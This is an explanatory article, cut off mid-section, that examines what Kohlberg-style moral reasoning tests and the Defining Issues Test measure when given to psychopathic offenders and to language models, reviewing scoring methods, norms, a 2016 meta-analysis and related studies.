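# What verbal moral reasoning tests measure in offenders and in language models

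## The tests, and the offenders and language models that take them

Stage tests grade the reasons people give for their moral judgments. They are based on the work of Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987), an American psychologist who held that moral reasoning develops through six stages, from avoiding punishment up to universal principles. In Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview, people explain in their own words how someone should resolve a dilemma, and trained scorers assign a stage. In the Defining Issues Test (DIT), a written test that James Rest and colleagues first published in 1974, people rate and rank prewritten reasons. About half a million people had taken the DIT by the end of the 1990s. Psychologists have also given stage tests to prisoners, including some with psychopathy, a personality pattern of shallow feeling, lack of remorse, manipulation and antisocial conduct. More recently,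 researchers have given them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

The best-known dilemma in these tests is whether a man called Heinz may steal a drug that could save his wife, who is dying of cancer. An inventor in the town has the drug, and Heinz has already tried other ways of getting it.

Suppose a man in prison for violent robbery, who has never shown remorse, says that Heinz may steal the drug. He explains that the right to life comes before the right to property, and that no fair-minded person would agree to a law that ranked them the other way round. If a chatbot gives much the same answer, a scorer who sees only the words has to put both answers at a high stage.

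Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, recount a 1977 study in which Link and colleagues found that psychopathic people scored higher than non-psychopaths on a moral reasoning interview, though other researchers have found no difference or the opposite. Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, gave the second version of the Defining Issues Test (DIT) to four chatbots in August 2025, and all four scored at or above the usual average for graduate students. Few people would conclude that these psychopathic people or chatbots are unusually good. But the students took the same kind of test, so it is fair to ask what a high score shows about a student, too.

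### Kohlberg's stages

Kohlberg grouped the six stages into three levels. The reasons below are invented examples of what a scorer listens for.

| Level | What settles the question | A reason about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | Stage 1: avoiding punishment. Stage 2: one's own interests, and fair swaps with other people | "He'd better not. He would go to jail." |
| Conventional | Stage 3: the approval of others and good relations with them. Stage 4: law, duty and social order | "It's against the law, and you can't have everyone choosing which laws to keep." |
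| Post-conventional | Stage 5: rights and fair agreements, even against existing law. Stage 6: universal principles such as justice and human dignity | "Her right to live outranks the inventor's right to his profit, whatever the law says." |

Scorers grade the reason a person gives and ignore the verdict. A Stage 2 speaker can say Heinz should steal the drug because he would be lonely without his wife, and a Stage 1 speaker can say he shouldn't, for fear of the police. Marshall and colleagues explain that a high scorer may also favour the theft because a life matters more than obeying a law, or oppose it because stealing would undermine legal rules that hold society together.

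That second reason is close to Stage 4, which makes it hard to score. A scorer has to decide whether the speaker thinks people should obey the law simply because it is the law, or sees the law as an arrangement that people could justify to one another. Much of the skill in scoring lies in making distinctions like this one, and so does much of the risk that good phrasing will earn a higher mark than the reasoning deserves.

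Kohlberg also believed that higher stages are better morally as well as developmentally. His account of the top stage drew heavily on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules of justice people would accept if they reasoned impartially. Critics have objected that the scheme favours individualistic cultures, has a gender bias, and neglects emotion and intuition. Rest's group kept the claim that higher is better but loosened the definition of the top level. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) defines post-conventional thinking as appealing to ideals that others could share and that are open to criticism, a definition that utilitarians, libertarians and communitarians can all meet.

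### The interview

In the Moral Judgment Interview, the interviewer presents a dilemma and the person says what the character should do. The interviewer then asks for reasons and follows up until the person's reasoning is reasonably clear. A scorer compares the explanation with a long manual, which Kohlberg's group worked on for decades and published in 1987. The scorer tries to set aside the content of the answer (the wife, the drug, the police) and assess its structure, meaning how the person connects ideas such as duty, rights and fairness. Most people mix stages, so the scorer weighs how often each one appears and may record a major and a minor stage.

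This makes the interview a production test, meaning that the person has to compose the moral reasons. Kohlberg thought interview scoring was nearly free of error. Rest's group disagreed, and *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) gives one reason. People sounded like Rawls when Kohlberg interviewed them, and like feminists when the psychologist Carol Gilligan, a critic of Kohlberg, did. When James Youniss and Miranda Yates interviewed young people about their moral actions, the young people denied that they had reasoned at all. Rest's group suggested that people may be unable to directly observe how they reach a moral judgment, and may repeat whatever theory they have picked up from psychologists.

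Rest's group also objected that an interviewer credits people only with what they can put into words. A three-year-old follows rules of grammar without being able to state them, and an adult might similarly grasp a moral principle without being able to defend it aloud. The group thought this was one reason so few people reach Stages 5 and 6 in interviews.

The complaint implies that interviews underestimate the understanding of ordinary people who are inarticulate. If so, they may also overestimate the understanding of people who are fluent, and clinicians treat a glib manner as one sign of psychopathy. A language model is an extreme case, since its developers train it to produce fluent text.

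### The Defining Issues Test

The DIT is a recognition test, in which the person picks among reasons that someone else has supplied. Kohlberg was friendly to the project, but he used to say that getting a measure of moral development from a multiple-choice form was like alchemy.

The original test has six stories, Heinz among them. The revision of 1999, the DIT-2, has five. One of the new stories is about Mustaq Singh, a villager in northern India whose family is close to starving while a rich man hoards food so as to sell it later at a higher price. Singh is thinking of stealing some. A person who takes the test does three things with the story:

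1. They mark on a seven-point scale how far they favour Singh's taking the food.
2. They read 12 short items, most of them questions, and rate the importance of each one from "great" to "no".
3. They choose the four most important items and rank them.

One item is about whether Singh has the courage to risk getting caught, and another is about whether people should uphold the community's laws. A third reads: "What values are going to be the basis for social cooperation?" The level each item represents is not hard to guess, although a reader who has never thought about the basis of social cooperation may well find the third one vague and move on.

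The items are deliberately vague. They are fragments of arguments, with just enough wording to suggest a line of thought, and Rest and colleagues expected readers to complete them using ideas they already held. They called those ideas schemas, and by this time they had stopped claiming to measure six separate stages. The DIT distinguishes three schemas: personal interest (Kohlberg's Stages 2 and 3), maintaining norms (Stage 4) and post-conventional (Stages 5 and 6). It omits Stage 1 because anyone who reads well enough to take the test has probably moved past that stage.

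Researchers don't know whether a language model has anything like a schema, but they can put it through the same steps. Han and Chua had each chatbot read a story and choose an action, then rate the 12 items, then rank four of them. They repeated the whole test ten times per chatbot because the answers vary from run to run.

### Working out a score

The usual measure is the P score, the share of a person's ranking points that goes to post-conventional items. In each story, the item ranked first gets 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1, for a total of 10.

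Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*. The ranking is 12, 7, 3, 9, and only items 12 and 3 are post-conventional. These two items rank first and third, so they earn 4 + 2 = 6 points out of 10, and the P score for the story is 60. If they had ranked third and fourth, they would have earned 2 + 1 = 3 points, and the score would be 30. The P score for the whole test is the percentage of available points earned across all the stories, out of 60 points on the original DIT and 50 on the DIT-2.

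The decision about Heinz or Singh does not affect the P score, in keeping with Kohlberg's rule. The score is also relative, because points that go to one item cannot go to another. A high P score means that someone put principles ahead of the other items on the list, but it doesn't measure how much they care about any of them.

The highest possible P score on the original test is 95, as Rest, Thoma and colleagues point out in *Alchemy and Beyond* (1997). Three of the six stories, including Heinz, have only three post-conventional items, so nobody can score above 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 points on each. A person who ranked items at random would average about 29 over the six stories, because random ranking earns an average of 25 on stories with three post-conventional items among the 12 and 33 on stories with four.

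Many researchers now prefer the N2 score, which adds to the P score a measure of how much higher a person rates post-conventional items than personal-interest items. N2 is on the same scale as the P score, and the two rarely differ by much, with a correlation of about 0.95.

### What people score

In the study that introduced the DIT-2, Rest and colleagues gave both versions to 200 students at four levels of education. These were the averages:

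| Group | Original DIT, P score | DIT-2, N2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth grade (about age 14) | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| New college students | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| College seniors | 33.7 | 40.4 |
| Graduate and professional students | 53.9 | 53.3 |

The rise with education is steep, and larger samples show it too. In samples that run from junior high school to people with doctorates, education accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in scores. The ninth graders averaged less than random ranking would have earned them, which suggests that they were not guessing. They were choosing other items on purpose. (That figure rests on only about 20 of them, because the checks for careless answers removed more than half the group.)

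Scores vary widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 10 to 14 points within each group, so many college seniors outscore many graduate students. The top group was also unusual, with 37 dentistry students, 13 seminarians and three doctoral students in moral philosophy.

Other norms do not quite match. Tanmay and colleagues, drawing on older surveys, give P scores of about 20 for junior high school students, 30 for senior high school students, 40 to 46 for college students and average adults, and 53 to 63 for graduate students. The mean P score of 32,898 people who took the DIT-2 between 2005 and 2009 was only 35.1, according to Westmont College's *Annual Assessment Report* for 2022–23. *Moral reasoning development* (Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest recent set of norms, based on 73,740 tests from 2011 to 2020. It found that scores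 generally rise with education, but not consistently.

Whether a chatbot's score suggests that it reasons "like a graduate student" or "like an average adult" depends on which figures the score is compared with. A P score of 45 is ordinary for an adult by the older figures, but well above the typical test-taker's score by the figures for 2005 to 2009. A score around 60 is high by any of them.

According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, professionals in political science and philosophy had the highest P scores in the early research, and Rest used them to anchor the upper end of the scale. A person with a very high score therefore ranks reasons much like people who argue about principles professionally. Those professionals may be morally wiser than other people, but they have certainly had more practice with the kinds of reasons the test presents.

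### Psychopathy and the criminal record

Researchers usually assess psychopathy in offenders with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained rater interviews the offender at length, reads the institutional file, and scores 20 items as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present), for a total between 0 and 40. Psychopathy comes in degrees, and the cut-off is a convention. The usual cut-off is 30, but many European researchers use 25 because European offenders tend to score lower than North American ones.

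The rater needs the file because some of the traits to be judged are superficial charm, lying and manipulation, and nobody should rely on a manipulative man's own account of how honest he is. Stage tests have no equivalent of the file, so the scorer of a moral interview works only from the person's words.

Most of the items fall into two groups, listed in *Psychopathic traits among a consecutive sample of Finnish pretrial fire-setting offenders*. The first covers feeling and dealings with others: charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow emotion, lack of empathy and refusal to accept responsibility. The second covers an unstable and antisocial way of life, including impulsivity, irresponsibility and poor self-control. According to *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, the first group has 8 items and the second has 10,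 which leaves two in neither.

A criminal record alone is not enough to reach either cut-off. A man with the maximum score on every lifestyle and antisocial item, and on the two leftover items, gets only 20 + 4 = 24 points if he feels remorse, has normal empathy and shows none of the other traits in the first group. To reach 30, he would need at least 6 points for first-group traits such as coldness and deceit.

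Many offenders do not have psychopathy. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* cites a German forensic sample with an average PCL-R score of 19.3, in which only 26% reached the lower cut-off of 25. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* divides violent men, all diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder, into those with psychopathy and those without. So a study that compares prisoners with students is mostly a study of crime, schooling and circumstance. A study of psychopathy has to compare offenders who score high on the PCL-R with offenders who score low, or examine scores across their whole range.

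### Where a language model gets its moral arguments

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the word that actually came next more likely. To predict court judgments, sermons, advice columns and philosophy essays, the model has to learn how moral arguments usually go, including which ones other writers find persuasive. Developers then shape how the model answers, in a stage called post-training. They train it to imitate good sample answers. They also have people or other models rate its own answers, and adjust it to produce more of the kind that rates well. Raters presumably prefer a thoughtful answer about right and wrong to a callous one, so post-training gives the model further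 training in moral argument.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much each phase of training contributes to a model's DIT score. Tanmay and colleagues thought that conventional moral values were certainly present in the training data. They could only speculate about the source of GPT-4's post-conventional answers, because OpenAI had not disclosed what went into the model. They suggested that the post-training data might have held many examples of such reasoning, or that the ability might have emerged without anyone aiming for it. The test itself may also be in a model's training data, since the Heinz dilemma is famous and Rest's group published the whole Singh story, with all its items, in a journal.

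People also learn moral argument from books and from the approval of others, and coaching raises their scores. A review of more than 50 teaching programmes found a moderate gain on the DIT after classes in which students discussed dilemmas (an effect size of 0.41, against 0.09 for comparison groups). But people learn from less text than language models do, and they have usually had to live with others while learning to talk about how to treat them.

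### What a high score might reflect

A high score could reflect at least three things: knowing what is wrong, being able to explain why, and behaving well. In most people these probably develop together, since children learn all three from the same parents and teachers, so they are hard to separate in a sample of students. Psychopathic offenders and language models are useful because they may have some of the three without the others.

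A high score may reflect moral knowledge, meaning that the test-taker knows which acts people consider wrong and why. Someone with this knowledge should be able to judge unfamiliar acts correctly, even without a list of reasons to choose from. Knowledge alone implies little about conduct, because a person can know that theft is wrong and still steal. Some researchers think this describes psychopathy. Marshall and colleagues cite Maaike Cima and colleagues, who concluded in 2010 that psychopathic offenders understand moral principles but do not care about them. (Philosophers dispute whether someone who is never moved by a moral judgment has really made one.) The philosopher Neil Levy has argued instead that psychopaths lack the relevant moral knowledge and are therefore not morally responsible. If he is right, a psychopathic offender's high score must reflect something other than that knowledge.

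A high score might come from moral articulacy, the ability to produce or pick out moral reasons that others judge to be good. This is a real skill and goes beyond a taste for long words, which the DIT includes a few grand-sounding but meaningless items to detect. If a score mainly reflects articulacy, it should rise with verbal ability and exposure to moral argument. It should tend to drop when the dilemma is unfamiliar, or when a moral problem comes up during another task without being labelled as one. It should not predict conduct among people of equal verbal ability.

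The most hopeful reading is that a score reflects values, meaning standing dispositions that guide what an agent does, even when that means giving something up and when nobody is grading its words. The DIT's developers lean toward this reading, assuming that the schemas a person brings to the test also guide that person's decisions outside it. If so, among offenders who are equally good with words, the higher scorers should treat other people better, in prison and after release. A language model with a high score should avoid lying during a long task, even when a lie would help it finish and nothing in its instructions mentions ethics.

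## Stage scores of psychopathic offenders

Comparing psychopathic offenders with other offenders is the way to study psychopathy, but it can't show that psychopaths reason as well as everyone else, because prisoners in general may score like teenagers. Writers on psychopathy sometimes cite these comparisons as if they showed this.

### Delinquent boys

Most of the early studies tested boys. Campagna and Harter (1975) compared 44 sociopathic and normal boys matched on IQ ("sociopathic" is an older word for much the same pattern as "psychopathic"). The sociopathic boys gave less mature reasons. Intelligence is unlikely to explain the difference because the groups were matched on IQ, but Campagna and Harter did not compare the sociopathic boys with other delinquents.

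*The Relationship of Moral and Cognitive Development to Dimensions of Juvenile Delinquency* (Prentice and Jurkovic, 1975) compared psychopathic boys with two other groups of delinquents and a group of high school students. Prentice and Jurkovic used records of behaviour, personality and life history to pick three groups of 12 from about 120 boys aged 12 to 17 in an institution. The psychopathic boys did harm with little guilt or remorse. The "neurotic" boys felt a great deal of guilt and anxiety, and the "subcultural" boys were fairly well socialised but followed delinquent friends. The fourth group was 12 boys from a public high school in an area with a lot of delinquency.

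Each boy discussed three of Kohlberg's dilemmas, and scorers converted the answers to a scale from 100 to 600. The high-school boys had larger vocabularies, so Prentice and Jurkovic adjusted the scores for vocabulary. The psychopathic boys still relied more on Stages 1 and 2, while the other three groups reasoned at about Stage 3. One psychopathic boy gave a clear example of Stage 1 reasoning when asked about conscience. He said "I don't have a real big conscience" and talked about a house he had robbed and how the prospect of getting caught had stayed on his mind.

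However, the gap between the psychopathic and the neurotic boys reached only p < .10, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large up to one time in ten. Researchers usually require a threshold of one in twenty.

The psychopathic boys also did worse on two physics puzzles, about how a balance and a pendulum behave, and on a game where they guessed which of two money boxes the experimenter would choose. Their low moral scores may therefore reflect a general difficulty with abstract reasoning, which adjusting for vocabulary would not correct for.

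Thirteen years later, Lee and Prentice (1988) reported a larger study in *Interrelations of Empathy, Cognition, and Moral Reasoning with Dimensions of Juvenile Delinquency*. They tested 150 delinquents from a large state facility, sorted into the same psychopathic, neurotic and subcultural groups, and 18 boys with no record. This time each boy answered two dilemmas. The delinquents as a whole reasoned less maturely than the boys with no record, but the three delinquent groups did not differ significantly from one another.

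The larger study deserves more weight. With only 12 boys in a group, a comparison has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, around 1.2 standard deviations. When a study this small finds a difference, it probably overestimates its size. Still, two dilemmas give a rougher score than three, and Lee and Prentice could have missed a modest difference.

Chandler and Moran (1990), in *Psychopathy and moral development*, reported results that fell between these findings. They gave 60 delinquents aged 14 to 17 and 20 other boys tests of moral reasoning, understanding of social conventions, empathy, socialisation and autonomy. The delinquents lagged behind the other boys on every measure, and some of the measures also distinguished the more psychopathic delinquents from the less psychopathic. Chandler and Moran thought the measures of moral will and sentiment added something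 that a test of reasoning leaves out.

Another problem with Kohlberg's dilemmas is that a boy has nothing at stake in them. In 1989, Trevethan and Walker compared how 44 youths reasoned about hypothetical and real dilemmas. Few studies make this comparison. Marshall and colleagues note that every study in their meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies, discussed below) used hypothetical scenarios that people are very unlikely to face.

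### The study in which psychopaths scored higher

The idea that psychopaths might be better at moral reasoning comes largely from a 1977 study by Link, Scherer and Byrne in the *Canadian Psychiatric Association Journal*. Marshall and colleagues say the psychopaths scored significantly higher on Kohlberg's interview, but they do not give the sample size or the size of the difference, and the study is not in the table of results they pooled.

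Link and colleagues identified psychopaths before the PCL-R manual came out in 1991, so they had to use another method and may well have picked different people from those a rater would pick today. They also scored the interviews by rules older than Kohlberg's final manual.

*Psychopathy and moral reasoning* (O'Kane, Fawcett and Blackburn, 1996) assessed 40 patients of the Special Hospitals, which are high-security psychiatric hospitals in England. It used the PCL-R, a second measure of psychopathic personality, and the legal category of "psychopathic disorder". The three methods showed little agreement about who was a psychopath. A study from 1977 and one from 1996 could therefore have different results simply because they identified psychopaths differently.

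### What happens when IQ is taken into account

In the O'Kane study, patients with higher PCL-R scores tended to score lower on the Defining Issues Test. But they also tended to have lower IQs, and the link between psychopathy and moral reasoning no longer held once O'Kane and colleagues controlled for IQ.

The method they used is partial correlation. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two scores have no linear relation. If P stands for psychopathy, D for the DIT score and I for IQ, the correlation between P and D with IQ held constant is:

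r(PD, holding I constant) = [r(PD) − r(PI) × r(DI)] ÷ √[(1 − r(PI)²) × (1 − r(DI)²)]

Marshall and colleagues list the size of the raw correlation in this sample as .30, so r(PD) is about −.30. If, for illustration, psychopathy correlated −.45 with IQ and the DIT correlated .50 with IQ, the numerator would be −.30 + .225 = −.075 and the denominator would be about .77. The partial correlation would then be roughly −.10, so IQ would account for about two thirds of the apparent moral deficit.

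Psychopathy may still have an effect of its own, because a sample of 40 people is too small to distinguish a weak link from none. At that size, a correlation has to reach about .31 to pass the usual test of significance, and even the raw correlation falls just short. O'Kane and colleagues also found a modest negative relation between moral reasoning and the antisocial aggression scale of their other measure.

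In another study, the link remained after the same adjustment. Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017), in *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*, gave the DIT-2, a vocabulary test and two psychopathy questionnaires to 191 American undergraduates. Students who described themselves as selfish, uncaring and manipulative had lower N2 scores, with a correlation of −.29, or −.26 after adjusting for vocabulary. Fearless, socially bold students also scored a little lower (−.18), while coldheartedness and impulsiveness were not significantly related to the score.

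Perhaps IQ matters less here because these students varied less in ability than the hospital patients did. The students were also a different kind of sample, 71% of them women and most in their first year of college. A student who admits to some manipulative attitudes on a questionnaire is very different from a patient with a PCL-R score of 30, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

### The 2016 meta-analysis

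Marshall and colleagues pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used stage tests, and others used sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether one may kill one person to save several. Across 11 samples, stage tests as a class had a correlation of .10 with psychopathy.

In their main analysis, Marshall and colleagues set the signs so that a positive correlation means a deficit. The .10 therefore means that more psychopathic people scored slightly lower. For particular scores they used the ordinary signs, so the −.22 they reported for the P score, from five studies, also means that more psychopathic people scored lower.

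They describe the .10 as statistically significant in the abstract, but the results section gives p = .11, which is not significant. They repeated the claim in their 2017 paper. The −.22 is significant (p < .001).

They also miscount the samples that took stage tests, giving 11 when the table lists 12. Five of these used the DIT or DIT-2, four used the Moral Judgment Test (in which people rate arguments for and against their own view), and three used the Sociomoral Reflection Measure, a written production test. The breakdown by test includes only two samples for that last measure, so the calculation probably left one out. Which one it left out could matter, because the three samples' results are not all in the same direction.

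#### How big is a correlation of .22?

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that is associated with the other. That share is 1% for a correlation of .10 and about 5% for a correlation of .22.

If people were split into a more psychopathic half and a less psychopathic half, and psychopathy were unrelated to P scores, 50% of the more psychopathic half would have below-average P scores. With a correlation of −.22 the figure would be about 57%, and with −.10 about 53%, assuming both scores are normally distributed. P scores would therefore identify psychopaths only slightly better than chance.

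The difference is also small in points. If P scores have a standard deviation of 12, a person one standard deviation above the average on psychopathy and a person one standard deviation below it should differ by about 5 points (2 × .22 × 12). On the DIT-2, a person gains 6 points by ranking one post-conventional item second in one story, in place of an item from a lower level.

#### Most of the people were not offenders

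The five DIT studies included 742 people. The largest, by Campbell and colleagues in 2009, had 472 community members, nearly four fifths of them women, who rated their own psychopathic traits. Another 191 were the undergraduates described above. The other 79 were offenders or patients: the 40 in the Special Hospitals, 29 violent offenders in a 2007 dissertation by Pennuto, and 10 federal inmates in a 1997 dissertation by Lose.

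The best-supported number in the meta-analysis mainly describes people outside prison. The pooling method gives small samples more weight than their share of participants, but the estimate still includes only 79 offenders. Marshall and colleagues found no significant difference between types of sample and concluded that mixing them was unlikely to explain the weak results. They also warned that their tests had little power to detect such differences, which seems more important.

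It is possible to pick out the offenders from the table, although the labels need some care. Marshall and colleagues label one study "forensic" when its title says that the participants were MBA students. They label another, a dissertation by Barb, as a community sample, when it tested juvenile delinquents. Adding Barb's study and two others, by Chang and by Pan, gives six samples of offenders or secure-hospital patients, 296 people in all. Here are their results with the signs turned round, so that a minus means that the more psychopathic offenders scored lower:

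| Study | People | Test | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose (1997) | 10 | DIT | −.59 |
| O'Kane and colleagues | 40 | DIT | −.30 |
| Pennuto (2007) | 29 | DIT-2 | −.06 |
| Pan (2009) | 98 | Moral Judgment Test | +.19 |
| Barb (2005) | 29 | Sociomoral Reflection Measure | +.30 |
| Chang (2001) | 90 | Sociomoral Reflection Measure | +.41 |

Three of the six results are negative and three are positive. Their simple average is almost exactly zero. The average weighted by sample size is about +.15, which would mean that the more psychopathic offenders scored slightly higher. These are rough calculations that ignore differences between the tests, so the +.15 deserves little confidence. But they don't support the view that psychopathic offenders do markedly worse on stage tests than other offenders.

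The individual numbers are very uncertain. Lose's −.59 comes from only 10 inmates, so the true figure could plausibly lie between about −.9 and slightly above zero. Chang's +.41 is more precise, with a plausible range of roughly +.2 to +.6. Most of this evidence has also had little scrutiny. Of the six studies, only the one from the Special Hospitals seems to have appeared in a journal, and at least four of the others are unpublished dissertations.

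Across stage tests and sacrificial dilemmas, Marshall and colleagues found that psychopaths showed an average deficit of .18 in published studies and .03 in unpublished ones. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). They suggest that the published literature may slightly overstate the link between psychopathy and poorer moral reasoning.

#### Does it depend on the kind of test?

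The three samples that took the DIT lean towards lower scores, while the two that had to write out their reasons lean towards higher ones. Link's psychopaths, who scored higher, also answered in their own words. This pattern might mean that glib offenders do well when they can compose an answer but lose that advantage when they have to choose from a list.

The studies of boys do not fit this explanation. Campagna and Harter's sociopathic boys and Prentice and Jurkovic's psychopathic boys did worse on Kohlberg's dilemmas, which also require production. Lee and Prentice's psychopathic boys did neither better nor worse than other delinquents. Age is also a confound, because Pan and Barb both tested juveniles, while the DIT samples appear from their descriptions to have been adults. Marshall and colleagues found results in opposite directions for adolescents and adults, but they had only two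 adolescent samples and call the finding preliminary.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to give both kinds of test to the same psychopathic offenders. In a study of prisoners in general, 67 men in Rimutaka prison in New Zealand took both the DIT and the Sociomoral Reflection Measure, a production test, and the results were similar. The men scored slightly above junior high school students on the DIT and at the level of people aged 14 to 17 on the Sociomoral Reflection Measure.

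However, men aged 32 or over scored higher on the DIT, while scores on the production test varied instead with education, ethnicity and social class. In a small prison study, the more psychopathic men might easily be older or less educated, and could then score higher on the DIT and lower on the production test for reasons unrelated to psychopathy.

#### Does it depend on the kind of psychopath?

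A total PCL-R score combines traits that may relate to moral reasoning in opposite ways. Among Pennuto's 29 violent offenders, psychopathy overall was almost unrelated to moral reasoning, but Marshall and colleagues report that the results differed across the parts of the PCL-R. Men who scored high for charm and grandiosity, for an impulsive way of life, or for a long antisocial record chose advanced moral reasons less often, while those who scored high for shallow feeling and callousness chose them more often.

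With 29 men and four sets of traits, this pattern could easily be due to chance. If it held up, it would count against the view that moral reasoning depends on feeling for other people. It would also count against the idea that charm earns high scores, although people have no chance to use charm on a list of printed items.

*Rational, emotional, or both* (2021) reports a study of 60 offenders in which the four parts of the PCL-R were related in contrasting ways to choices in sacrificial dilemmas. This suggests that studies of total scores may find little because opposite effects cancel out. But choosing whether to sacrifice one person is a different task from ranking reasons on the DIT, so the study doesn't show that Pennuto's pattern would recur there.

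### Do psychopaths reason as well as anyone?

The stronger form of the popular claim is that psychopaths are better than other people at moral reasoning, perhaps because no feelings cloud their judgment. Its only support comes from Link's study and the unpublished work of Barb, Chang and Pan. Barb, Chang and Pan had a fair number of offenders, 217 between them, but they compared offenders with one another. The more psychopathic offenders could have scored higher than the rest and still well below a typical adult.

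The weaker claim is that psychopaths reason about as well as other people, and whether it holds depends heavily on who they are compared with. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), for example, cite Lee and Prentice among several early studies that found no deficits in psychopathy. This is right if it means that the psychopathic delinquents did no worse than other delinquents. But delinquents as a group, including the psychopathic boys, did worse than the boys with no record.

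The other studies that included non-delinquent boys had similar results. Campagna and Harter found that sociopathic boys scored below normal boys, and Prentice and Jurkovic found the same for psychopathic boys. Chandler and Moran's delinquents also scored below their controls. None of these studies is large, and boys in institutions differ from other boys in schooling and many other ways. But these studies come closest to testing whether psychopathic offenders reason normally, and their results suggest that such offenders do not.

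Lose's study and the one by O'Kane and colleagues found the largest deficits of any offender samples in the table, but the deficits were not statistically significant because the samples were so small. Marshall and colleagues accurately describe both studies as showing no significant association between psychopathy and moral development, but this is also easy to mistake for evidence that no association exists.

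The meta-analysis has since become a standard reference for the claim that psychopaths' moral judgment is close to normal. Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired*, uses it to criticise theories that trace psychopathy to a lack of emotion. These theories seem to imply that psychopaths cannot make proper moral judgments, but the pooled studies show little sign of that. Larsen still gives emotion a role but argues that it is a mistake to assume psychopaths have no emotions at all. If their emotions are merely weaker than other people's, their moral judgments should differ in degree.

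A small correlation fits that proposal, but it would also fit many other explanations, such as a difference in IQ. Larsen's objection concerns clinically diagnosed psychopaths, whereas by the sample descriptions only about 376 of the 4,376 people in the meta-analysis were offenders or patients, and many of those presumably fell below the cut-off for psychopathy. The evidence counts against a total inability to handle moral reasons, but it is much too limited to show that people with severe psychopathy have no deficit.

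More recent reviews have not settled the dispute. In a systematic review, also from 2020, Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths found "no consistent, well-replicated evidence" of deficits in moral judgment. A later paper, excerpted on the website Ethical Psychology, quotes that conclusion and objects that the review covered too narrow a set of dilemma studies. This disagreement is mostly about sacrificial dilemmas, which researchers seem to favour in recent work on offenders, so it adds little on stage tests.

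As far as anyone can tell, psychopathic offenders do about as well on stage tests as other offenders of similar intelligence. Some can produce or recognise high-stage reasons. Marshall and colleagues quote a line from 1962 that psychopaths "know the words, but not the music", and suggest that psychopathic people may give the socially appropriate answer because they know the norms or can learn them.

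A better study would be fairly easy to design. It would need about 160 offenders, all rated on the PCL-R and given both the DIT and an IQ test, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .22. The three offender studies that used the DIT had 79 people in total.

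## What offenders do when asked to judge acts rather than justify answers

A more direct way to test whether people know right from wrong is to describe an act and ask whether it is wrong. They can answer with a yes, a no or a number, so verbal skill helps them very little. If psychopathic offenders know which acts are wrong, they should do about as well as other people on these tasks, but they should do badly if their good scores on stage tests come only from skill with moral language.

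### Choosing an answer and composing one

In 1951, Simon, Holzberg and Unger tested women with psychopathy. The women answered normally when they could pick from a list of answers, but gave deviant answers when they had to use their own words.

These women did best when they only had to tick a box and worst when they were free to talk. This counts against the theory that psychopaths are fluent talkers who bluff their way through moral tests, because a bluffer should do better when talking. Perhaps the women could recognise a respectable answer on a list but did not think of it on their own.

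Simon and colleagues had to decide who was psychopathic without the PCL-R, because they published in 1951, four decades before its manual. Their result also conflicts with the loose pattern in the pooled stage tests, where psychopathic offenders did slightly better when they wrote their own reasons. Young and colleagues list the study among those that found no deficit in psychopathy, but this is true only of its multiple-choice half.

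There is little other evidence that psychopaths are unusually articulate. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who has worked on several studies of inmates, called psychopaths "famously articulate" in a blog post, *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* A reader asked whether this was true, or whether the articulate ones get more attention. Sinnott-Armstrong replied that he had never seen evidence for it, though the checklist's item on superficial charm might suggest it.

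### Wrong in itself, or only against the rules

In the moral/conventional task, people judge whether an act is wrong in itself (a moral wrong) or only because a rule or custom forbids it (a conventional wrong). Researchers usually ask them whether the act would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, a philosophical paper on whether psychopaths are responsible for what they do, children as young as three can sort some acts this way. They agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but they say that hitting another child is wrong whatever the teacher says.

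In a 1995 study, the psychologist James Blair gave this task to psychopathic adults. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes them as psychiatric hospital patients with the legal classification of psychopathic disorder. The patients had trouble telling the two kinds of act apart, and the study became the main evidence that psychopaths lack moral knowledge.

Blair's psychopathic patients tended to say that no violation was acceptable, whoever allowed it, even for minor violations like talking in class. This is the opposite of the mistake predicted by the usual explanation, a lack of empathy. Most people think hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it, because it hurts someone. A person unmoved by the victim's pain might see only a broken rule, and should therefore think that permission makes hitting acceptable.

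The offenders may have been trying to look good. A patient in a secure hospital has a strong incentive to seem reformed, and he might try to do so by condemning all rule-breaking as firmly as possible. In Blair's version of the task, he would then appear unable to distinguish moral from conventional wrongs, even if he understood the difference.

#### A version that strict answers can't beat

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) changed the task to remove this problem. They tested 109 incarcerated offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy and a comparison group of healthy people outside prison. They told participants in advance that half of the listed acts were wrong even without any rule against them, then asked which ones. Someone who put every act in that group would score no better than chance, so to do well an offender had to use whatever he knew about the difference.

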